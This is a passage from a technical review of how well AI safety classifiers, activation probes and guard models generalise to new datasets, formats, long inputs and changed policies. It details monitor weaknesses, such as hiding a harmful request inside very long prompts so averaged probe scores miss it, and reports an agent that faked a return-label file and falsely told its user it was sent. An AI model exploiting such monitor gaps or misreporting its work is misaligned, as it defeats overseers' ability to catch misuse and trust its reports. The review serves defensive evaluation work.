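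Some of that advantage came from similarity between the training and test data, since the probe that Fomin tested on HarmBench had been trained on AdvBench, and vice versa. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Broader training helps, but results from a random split are still unreliable. Fomin compared leave-one-dataset-out testing with ordinary cross-validation, which divides the shuffled data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The table gives the AUROC of probes on four models.

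| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With an AUROC of 0.996, a random harmless sample scores higher than a random harmful one about 4 times in 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.912, this happens about 88 times in 1,000, or 22 times as often.

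Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe tends to score lower than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks its own dataset well. But some probes also ranked samples badly within a single dataset. Among the six datasets that mix harmful and harmless samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

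One-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap either, because it averaged 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets. Differing definitions of harm may account for some of this. One of the five includes political bias among its attack types, and a probe trained on the others would be unlikely to learn to flag that.

Results also varied widely between datasets and models. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama 3.1 8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in the output of an agent's tools, but only 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Two probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which took activations from different layers, caught 28.7% and 64.8% of the same attacks. Developers who move a probe to a new model therefore have to repeat the whole test, even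 if the new model is a larger one from the same family.

Fomin also tested existing guards. The table compares two of them with the Llama 3.1 8B probe, with the probe's threshold set to match each guard's false-positive rate. The other columns show the share of each kind of attack caught.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions | Secret extraction |
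|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

Llama Guard catches nearly all the plainly harmful requests, which its developers trained it to find, but misses most attacks of other kinds. At the same false-positive rate, the probe's detection rate varies less across kinds of attack. At PromptGuard's lower false-positive rate, the probe does worse than PromptGuard on three of the four kinds. The probe had also trained on other datasets with the same kinds of attack, so its lead over Llama Guard is more evidence of transfer to new sources than to new kinds of attack.

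Fomin reports no InjecAgent scores for the two guards because neither can accept the benchmark's tool definitions. The probe caught 87.9% of the InjecAgent attacks at the 3% false-positive rate. An operator testing guards on new formats should count a missing score like this as a failure, because the guard gives no protection in that format.

Two smaller detectors designed for prompt injection failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught none of the harmful requests and 8% of the planted instructions. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless text.

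#### What the feature analysis explains

Fomin looked for the causes of the gap with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, each meant to represent one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight *w*. Fomin then measured how much of a feature's weight remains when a dataset is missing from the training data, and took the worst case:

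retention of feature *j* = smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*ⱼ(without dataset *i*) / *w*ⱼ

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 3%, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama, the count is 7 with a 30% cut-off and 28 with a 70% cut-off.

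Removing all 14 of these shortcuts from the Llama probe changed its AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The retention score can still help a reviewer understand why a probe flagged a prompt, because it shows which of the features behind the flag depend on a single dataset.

In a second experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for removing random directions. It should have risen or stayed the same if the 16 directions carried only information about the source. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The signals for source and harm seem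 to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven standard training remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

### Long inputs and conversations

Kramár and colleagues found the weakness on long prompts, mentioned earlier, while testing probes that detect cyber misuse in requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept several kinds of data out of training and out of validation, which they used to choose thresholds and pick the best of 100 training runs.

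| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding requests | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
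| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Machine-generated jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and even their ordinary requests differ. The training set includes traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test sets include traffic from another. The ordinary requests in the validation set are unrelated to coding, and those in the test set are all about coding.

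The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them from code repositories, and the long attacks place a harmful request among similar material. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so the request barely changes the result. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. The linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, still missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

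The researchers' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. It has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights *v*. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σ over heads *h* of max over tokens *j* ( *v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ )

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* after a small network has processed it. Harmless text can no longer dilute the harmful request, however long the prompt is, and the MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens is also more likely than a short one to contain a token that scores high by mistake, and the probe flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts.

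For further work, the researchers chose a compromise probe that takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A single stray token is less likely to trigger this probe, but a short harmful passage still can.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Machine-generated jailbreaks missed |
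|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

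An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better on them than the window probe, but training it took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts. The window probe was trained only on short prompts, so its better design solved most of this problem without new data.

Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks remain hard to detect. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. It also missed 42.5% of the machine-generated jailbreaks, although Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text, missed about half as many of each, which is one reason to pass a probe's doubtful cases to a language model. But language models can also fail on long inputs. The smaller Gemini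 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks.

### Are new topics easier than new sources?

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested their guard on topics left out of its training data, but kept the data source the same. The guard has 86 million parameters and highlights the words behind each verdict. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a large collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and another on the same collection without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. Both versions gave only a safe or unsafe verdict. The table shows their F1 scores on the four topics.

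| Topic | Topic in training data | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard recognised three of the four topics about as well without training on them, probably because related harms stayed in the training data. For example, WildGuardMix has a second misinformation category and also covers hate speech and cyberattacks. It has no category closely related to copyright, the fourth topic.

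When copyright is left out of its training data, the guard may miss more than half of the unsafe copyright prompts, although Islam and Surdeanu call its score reasonable for an unseen topic. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set may contain no safe ones. If so, the guard can't raise false alarms on it, and an F1 of 62.2 corresponds to a recall of about 45%, compared with about 77% when copyright is in the training data.

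The same guard's score usually fell more when the source changed. Each row of the next table covers one test set. Scores are comparable only within a row, because F1 depends on how much of the test set is harmful. In ToxicChat, fewer than 7% of the prompts are harmful.

| Test set | Trained on AEGIS 2.0 | Trained on WildGuardMix | Trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
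| WildGuardMix | 75.6 | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| ToxicChat | 67.6 | 55.3 | 68.7 |

Training on a different source lowered performance by 1 to 20 points, with an average of about 10. The source also affected how often alarming words led to false positives. The guard flagged 40% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on AEGIS 2.0, but only 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. The choice of training data can therefore greatly reduce the reliance on trigger words that Wang and colleagues found.

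Fomin also leaves out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% when only the tested dataset was left out and 69.8% when all jailbreak data was left out. The result for planted instructions was similar. Training on other datasets of the same kind had hardly helped, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the new dataset itself. Plainly harmful requests were the exception, since accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, as described earlier.

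Classifiers seem to handle new topics better than new sources and formats, as long as the training data include a related harm. But the evidence is thin, because it rests largely on four topics in one dataset, and a new source usually brings new topics and new labelling rules. A better experiment would test one classifier on a new topic from a familiar source, a familiar topic from a new source, and a new topic from a new source. Comparing the three results would show how much of the drop in performance each change causes.

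### Open guard models in 2026

Most operators use a guard someone else trained and often can't retrain it with datasets left out, so they have to rely on comparisons of finished models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four datasets. The table shows seven of the guards, with false-positive rates calculated from the reported recall and precision.

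| Guard | Parameters | Recall, all data | False-positive rate | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | Recall, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 46% | 80.1% | 94.8% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77.3% | 31% | 73.0% | 88.3% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% | 66.6% | 93.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 25% | 62.4% | 85.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% | 37.9% | 65.3% |
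| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 7% | 20.2% | 36.3% |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards aren't safer and that guards with high precision and low recall are dangerous. Size and recall were almost unrelated across all 14 models. But the guards with the highest recall also raised the most false alarms, so much of the ranking reflects how readily each guard flags content, harmful or not.

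The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday traffic. All the harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that an automated tool scored for toxicity. The researchers counted a sample as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. About 79% of the samples they counted as harmless scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many may have been borderline.

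That dataset also tests for toxicity, while many guards are meant to detect dangerous requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92.2% of the HarmBench prompts in the comparison but only 22.0% of the toxic texts. It also caught 80.7% of violent content and 12.1% of profanity, but the profanity came mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, so that gap may be due to the source of the texts rather than their topic.

Qwen3Guard ranked first only because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have ranked tenth, with a recall of 46.8%. Its false-positive rate would have fallen from 46% to about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, and it would still have caught nearly twice as much harmful content as gpt-oss-safeguard.

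## Training a classifier for wider coverage

When a held-out test shows that a classifier misses some kind of harm, developers often have too few examples of that harm to train on. Records of AI agents sabotaging their users' work are scarce, and a rule that an operator has just written has no recorded violations. Developers have therefore tried to get wider coverage from the data they already have. They can train the classifier on a related task, rewrite existing cases in other formats, or append an instruction that changes a probe's input.

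### Learning from a related task

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training a model to recognise one harm makes it better at recognising another. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to read a written criterion and a transcript, then answer "1" if the transcript met the criterion and "0" if it didn't. As with other guard models, the score comes from the relative probability of the two answers. Only that token counted in training, so the examples didn't teach the models to reason about their answers.

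One training set had about 50,000 synthetic conversations of two messages each, and the question was whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. Martin and Roger then changed both the question and the material. They showed the models records of AI agents working on coding tasks, and asked whether the agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. The cyber conversations contain no agents and no hidden tasks. Training on them still produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. If *A* is the AUROC on agent records, then

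share recovered = (*A* after cyber training − *A* before training) / (*A* after agent-record training − *A* before training)

Suppose the AUROC was 0.70 before training and 0.90 after training on agent records. A 75% recovery would then mean 0.85 after cyber training.

The comparison doesn't seem biased in favor of cyber training. The agent records for training came from two environments and those for testing came from two others, so the directly trained models were also tested in unfamiliar environments. Martin and Roger also picked the learning rate that worked best for direct training, which if anything lowers the 75%.

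Cyber harm, the training task closest to the target, transferred best. Training on chemical harm or the sentiment of film reviews helped less with agent records. But film reviews did surprisingly well on another test, where the model has to detect when reasoning about a biology question secretly includes work on a maths problem. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test. That can't be the whole explanation, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. Some of the apparent transfer may come from practice at turning a judgement into a one-word answer. Showing that a classifier learned something about harm therefore requires a comparison with training on an unrelated task, such as film reviews.

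Transfer can also be weak within what looks like a single topic. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers fine-tuned models to detect lies, using half of the lie types they had collected. The AUROC reached 0.95 on those types but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

Related data still help a developer who has some target data but not enough. Martin and Roger trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of agent records plus more and more cyber conversations, each with its own question. Performance on agent records was still improving when the cyber conversations outnumbered the agent records 14 to 1.

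Some forms of robustness transferred too. The researchers inserted text meant to mislead the classifier into users' messages in the cyber data and kept the correct labels. The resulting model was harder to mislead with similar text in an agent's own messages, though the size of the effect depended on the learning rate.

A developer with transcripts but no labels can also train on a model's own verdicts, because these models judge better when they reason first. Martin and Roger had a model reason about each transcript, used its verdicts as labels for one-token training, and repeated this five times. This worked almost as well as training on the true labels. However, any mistake the model makes consistently becomes a label, and they tested the method on a narrow set of tasks.

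These results come from a handful of tasks and almost entirely from one family of models. In a preliminary test on GPT-OSS-20B, a model built to reason before every answer, the verdicts it gave after reasoning improved only slightly and inconsistently. The language model that wrote the cyber conversations was also instructed to avoid grey areas, so the classifiers learned from clear cases. It is unknown whether this training would help them distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder.

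### Overflowing and sticking

Training on a single question can also make a model worse. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect whether a conversation involved a cyberattack, then gave it conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. The model began to flag these conversations too, even though the question was still only about cyberattacks. They call this overflowing.

They also kept the cyber conversations and changed the question to "Is the user French?" The model answered this correctly before training, but afterwards it instead said yes when the user wanted help with a cyberattack, which they call sticking.

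Both failures happen because the model can learn a rule from the training examples and ignore the written question. The question never changed during training, so ignoring it caused no errors. The harmful conversations were about cyberattacks and the harmless ones were about matters such as defence, education and authorised security work. "Is this harmful?" and "Is this a cyberattack?" therefore had the same answer for every example, and nothing in training favoured the narrower rule. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons data do encourage a classifier to stay within its topic, because they include other harms as harmless examples.

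Overflow, such as a cyber classifier also catching requests for poisons, helps an operator who wants a low-compute general filter with a more careful check behind it. It is a problem when the operator acts on the topic, for example by sending flagged conversations to security analysts. It also changes what the score means, since a score calibrated as the probability of any harm overstates the probability of a cyberattack. An operator who relies on overflow can't assume it covers any particular other harm, so each one still needs its own held-out test.

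Sticking is harder to defend. It appeared when the material stayed the same and only the question changed, as happens when an operator edits a run-time policy and leaves the guard running on the same traffic. It didn't appear when Martin and Roger moved from cyber conversations to agent records, probably because the two look so different.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found signs of the same fault in DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to apply run-time policies. They took cases that broke a rule in a list, deleted the broken rule, and checked whether the guard called the cases safe. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard called 36% of them safe. A general-purpose Qwen3 model half its size, with no guard training, called 64% safe, and 82% when it reasoned first.

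Part of that gap may come from the general model's tendency to call content safe, since it also caught few violations when the list was complete. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues trained their own guard on lists that never repeated. On a test with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it was right 72.2% of the time, barely ahead of the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard at 71.8%, so training on varied lists doesn't seem to be enough.

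Martin and Roger had more success when they followed the classification training with ordinary instruction training. They trained the model on 200,000 general requests, each with its own instruction. This largely corrected both overflowing and sticking, and only slightly lowered performance on the original task. It probably works because a model can't answer such varied requests without reading the instruction, so training no longer rewards ignoring it.

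The order of the two stages matters. A classification example contributes one token to training, the verdict, while an answer to a general request averages about 4,000. In one experiment, the classification data supplied 3,000 tokens and the instruction data supplied 800 million. When the researchers shuffled the two together, the verdicts hardly influenced the model. When they put all the classification data first, the model kept most of what it had learned from it, at all three model sizes. Giving each verdict 125 times its normal weight also helped. The instruction answers came from the same Qwen3 model being trained, so that the instruction stage would not also teach it a new writing style. A developer who uses answers from another model may see a different result.

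### One case in several formats

Learning from a related task helps a classifier with new harms, but harms it already knows can also appear in new formats. Pham and colleagues' UniGuard addresses this by training a classifier on the same case in different forms. They chose 1,000 cases, both clear and difficult, from four publicly available safety datasets. A language model then rewrote each case as a conversation, as records of a single agent at work, and as records of several agents working together. In one example, a privacy leak becomes a record in which a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning from the other agents in its group.

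The 1,000 cases grew to 8,482 training samples, of which 5,986 are agent records. The agent records are split almost evenly between safe and unsafe versions, so the guard can't treat the agent-record format as a sign of danger. Pham and colleagues used the samples to train the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Ordinary training would teach the guard to label each sample separately. To make it treat different versions of a case alike, they added a contrastive loss, a penalty that depends on how the model represents pairs of samples. The model turns each sample *i* into a list of 256 numbers, *z*ᵢ, scaled to length 1. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results gives their similarity, which is 1 when they are identical. For a sample *i* and another version *p* of the same case with the same label, the loss is

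loss(*i*) = −log( e^(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σₐ e^(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₐ/τ) )

The sum covers *p* and the samples in the batch that *i* should differ from, which are samples of other cases and samples of the same case with the opposite label. The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity change the loss a lot. Suppose there is one sample to differ from, and its similarity to *i* is 0.7. If the matching version has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is about 2.9. If training raises that similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.2. To reach a low loss, the guard must therefore represent a harmful prompt and the matching harmful agent record as more similar to each other than to the other samples in the sum.

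The contrastive loss brought samples from the same case closer together, as intended. Pham and colleagues tested this on cases held out from training by finding each sample's nearest neighbour. The neighbour came from the same case 3% of the time in the original Qwen3Guard, 18% after training without the contrastive loss, and 43% in UniGuard.

#### The gain in F1

The main results are in F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

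F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both fairly high. A guard with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, even though the average of the two is 50%.

UniGuard raised F1 by an average of 45.12 points on three benchmarks whose formats were not in its training data. ATBench consists of long agent records in a new layout, PolicyGuardBench pairs records of web agents with a rule, and DynaBench pairs conversations with rules that a user might write. ATBench is not entirely new material, since most of UniGuard's training samples were also agent records of some kind.

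A gain of 45 points in F1 is much less decisive than it sounds, because a guard that flags everything can also score well. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share π of cases that are harmful, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is large whenever harmful cases are common. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts 497 unsafe records out of 1,000, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of 66.4. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation rate of 42.4% in PolicyGuardBench, and *AdaGuard* counts 267 violations among DynaBench's 543 cases.

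| F1 | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.4 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the new data, no added losses | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The original guard flagged very little on the two agent benchmarks. Replacing it with a rule that flags everything would have raised the average by about 40 points. UniGuard beats that rule by about 5 points on PolicyGuardBench and 9 on DynaBench, but has no advantage on ATBench.

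UniGuard doesn't necessarily flag everything in ATBench, because guards with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently. In Li, Luo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 61.9 and an accuracy of 45.3%, worse than a coin toss, while a large Qwen3 model had a slightly lower F1, 60.8, but an accuracy of 59.2%. Pham and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for UniGuard, so we can't tell from its F1 on ATBench which of these it resembles. UniGuard must have learned to distinguish some violations on the other two benchmarks, because its F1 there is higher than flagging every case would give, and a guard that flags cases at random can't be expected to achieve that.

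The table also shows that training on the rewritten cases without any added loss accounts for 32 of the 45 points, and the contrastive loss accounts for the rest. A further loss improves calibration but leaves F1 almost unchanged. Leaving the single-agent records out of the training data lowered F1 by about 4 points on each of the agent benchmarks. Leaving out the plain prompts made almost no difference, presumably because Qwen3Guard could already judge prompts.

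The guard still performed almost as well on ordinary prompts and answers. Across eight tests, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points and never by much more than one. This is good evidence that a developer can add formats to a small guard with little loss on the ones it already handled.

The method's weakness is that a language model wrote the agent records. Real records contain tool errors, memory from earlier sessions and long stretches of irrelevant output, while the synthetic ones average only about 1,000 tokens. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new domains or tools. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of UniGuard did hardly any better than the smallest, so the data probably limits performance.

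### Changing what a probe reads

A probe takes only the activations of the model it monitors, so it has no written question for a developer to change. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the activations by appending a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then applied the probe to the activations at the last token of that instruction.

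The model never writes this reply. The server has already stored the intermediate results for the user's message, so it can open a temporary branch, process the 29 extra tokens, run the probe on them and discard the branch. The check doesn't change the answer the user gets.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B with 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They left out one dataset at a time and compared each malicious set with the same pool of harmless text. They also varied the instruction to find out which part of it mattered. In one version, they asked the model to label the input "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. In another, they only asked it to read the message carefully. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with appending nothing.

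| Appended instruction | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Recall at 1% false positives, Llama | Recall, Qwen | Recall, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The meaningless labels did as well as the real ones on AUROC, so the improvement in ranking seems to come from asking for a classification of any kind, at least on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, the probe already ranked examples well on most datasets, so there was little to gain.

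With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, the real labels raised the Llama probe's average recall from about 31% to 51%, while the A/B instruction made the probe worse than no instruction. AUROC counts every harmful-harmless pair equally, but a deployed classifier depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. An operator should therefore name the real classes, even though the headline result suggests that the names don't matter. Recall at such a strict threshold varies a lot between datasets, so the direction of this effect is better established than its size.

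It is also less clear how much classification matters for probes that combine many tokens. On Gemma, David and Fomin tried a probe similar to Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax. At one layer, appending a remark about the ocean raised the AUROC from 90.8 to 95.3, almost as much as appending the real labels, which raised it to 95.4. At another layer, the remark lowered the AUROC from 95.6 to 94.5, while the real labels raised it to 97.0. Appended text usually helped these probes, but the best text varied with the model, layer and type of probe.

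The researchers offer a partial explanation. In Gemma, the direction in the activations that separates malicious from harmless text differed greatly between datasets. With an instruction appended, the directions nearly coincided, which would help a probe trained on one dataset work on another. The explanation fits Llama less well, because its directions already agreed without the instruction, yet adding the instruction still gained nearly 4 points.

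The method improves the ranking of the scores but does not calibrate them. On Gemma, accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 improved less than AUROC. Developers have to retrain the probe on activations from the end of the instruction. The new probe has its own scale of scores, so they also have to reset the threshold and recheck the calibration. All the tests used chat-style prompts, so there is no evidence yet that the instruction helps with agent records or long conversations.

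### Choosing by data and cost

An operator who can get tens of thousands of labelled examples in the format where the classifier will run should train on them. Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on nearly 50,000 pairs of web-agent records and rules from PolicyGuardBench. Its F1 there was 87.6, compared with 64.8 for UniGuard. When the researchers left one type of website out of training at a time, accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.8%, so the guard also worked on sites it had not seen. But the training gave almost no coverage outside that format. When Pham and colleagues tested the guard on ATBench, its F1 was 7.

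With fewer examples, the choice of method depends on what is missing. If the operator has labelled cases of the right harm but only as prompts and answers, the natural choice is to rewrite them in other formats. A thousand cases were enough to change a guard's behaviour, and the resulting guard is small enough to run on all traffic. The main work is checking that the labels are still correct after the rewriting.

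If the harm itself is new and examples are rare, data from a related harm are more useful. The operator should add any available examples of the new harm, vary the questions, and finish with instruction training. This approach requires fine-tuning a general language model and running it on every case. The smallest model that Martin and Roger trained has 8 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as UniGuard. Running a model of that size may be acceptable for agents that produce a few thousand records a day but not for a public chatbot.

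An operator who controls the main model and already has a probe on it can easily try appending an instruction, which adds only 29 tokens per check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. The instruction can't supply knowledge of a harm that is missing from the training data, so it complements better data rather than replacing it. Nobody has compared the three methods on the same test, but a developer could combine them.

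Any guard that accepts written policies needs a test for whether it sticks to the same verdict when the policy changes, which ordinary accuracy won't reveal. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) introduces such a test for images. Its 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk with realistic settings. For example, a medical policy permits nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy forbids it. The test has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, so each image appears under seven or eight sets of policies. Nearly all the images are allowed under some and blocked under others.

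The Policy Shift Score uses every pair of cases that share an image and a kind of risk but have different correct verdicts. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. Its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right for each combination of image and risk, averaged over all combinations. A guard that always gives an image the same verdict scores 0, however well it recognises dangerous content. A guard that decides each case by coin toss scores 25 on average.

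| Guard | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, without guard training | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner does far worse than random guessing on the pairs, despite its respectable-looking F1, so it must be ignoring the policy when it judges most images.

Song and colleagues trained their own guard in two stages. They first taught it to apply policies in random order, and then trained it on matched pairs in which the image stays the same and only the policy changes. Let *s*(block) be the guard's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, and *s*(allow) its score under the policy that permits it. The added loss is

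max( 0, *m* − [ *s*(block) − *s*(allow) ] )

The loss is zero once the guard's score under the forbidding policy is at least *m* higher than its score under the permitting one. Since the image is identical, the guard can achieve this only by using the policy. The additional pairs improved the 7-billion-parameter guard only when it was trained with this loss. Its average F1 was 72.9 after the first stage, and training on the pairs lowered it to 59.2 without the loss but raised it to 76.9 with it.

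The second stage raised the Policy Shift Score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. After that stage, the guard was still only 69.9% accurate on new policies, compared with 90% for people. An operator whose rules rarely change might do better to stop after the first stage.

The experiments cover still images and short, structured policies in English, so the figures don't transfer to text guards, but the same test works for them. An operator can take a few hundred cases that each break one rule, delete that rule from a copy of the policy for each case, and count how many cases the guard blocks under the full policy but allows under the shortened one.

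## Detecting failures that involve no attacker

In one task from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an AI agent to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher task-completion score.

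A jailbreak classifier has little evidence to use here, because the request is innocent and the false report reads like a true one. Detecting the falsehood requires comparing the report with what the agent's tools returned several steps earlier. Whether the report is a lie also depends on what the agent knew, because an agent that never saw the error would just be mistaken.

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, and tests can miss the failures. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a long-running model internally saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access to the model. The earlier successes with agents, such as the transfer from cyber misuse to dangerous actions and UniGuard's gains on agent records, mostly concern harmful acts that are visible in the record, while deception,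 cheating and a user's distress can be harder to see.

### Deception probes and kinds of lie

A deception probe is an activation probe that separates deceptive answers from honest ones. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe a typical way to train one. They run labelled honest and deceptive answers through a model and record the activations at one layer for each answer token. They then train a linear probe to score deceptive tokens close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. To judge a new answer, they average its activations across tokens and score the average. A simpler version sets the probe's weights to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one, instead of fitting them.

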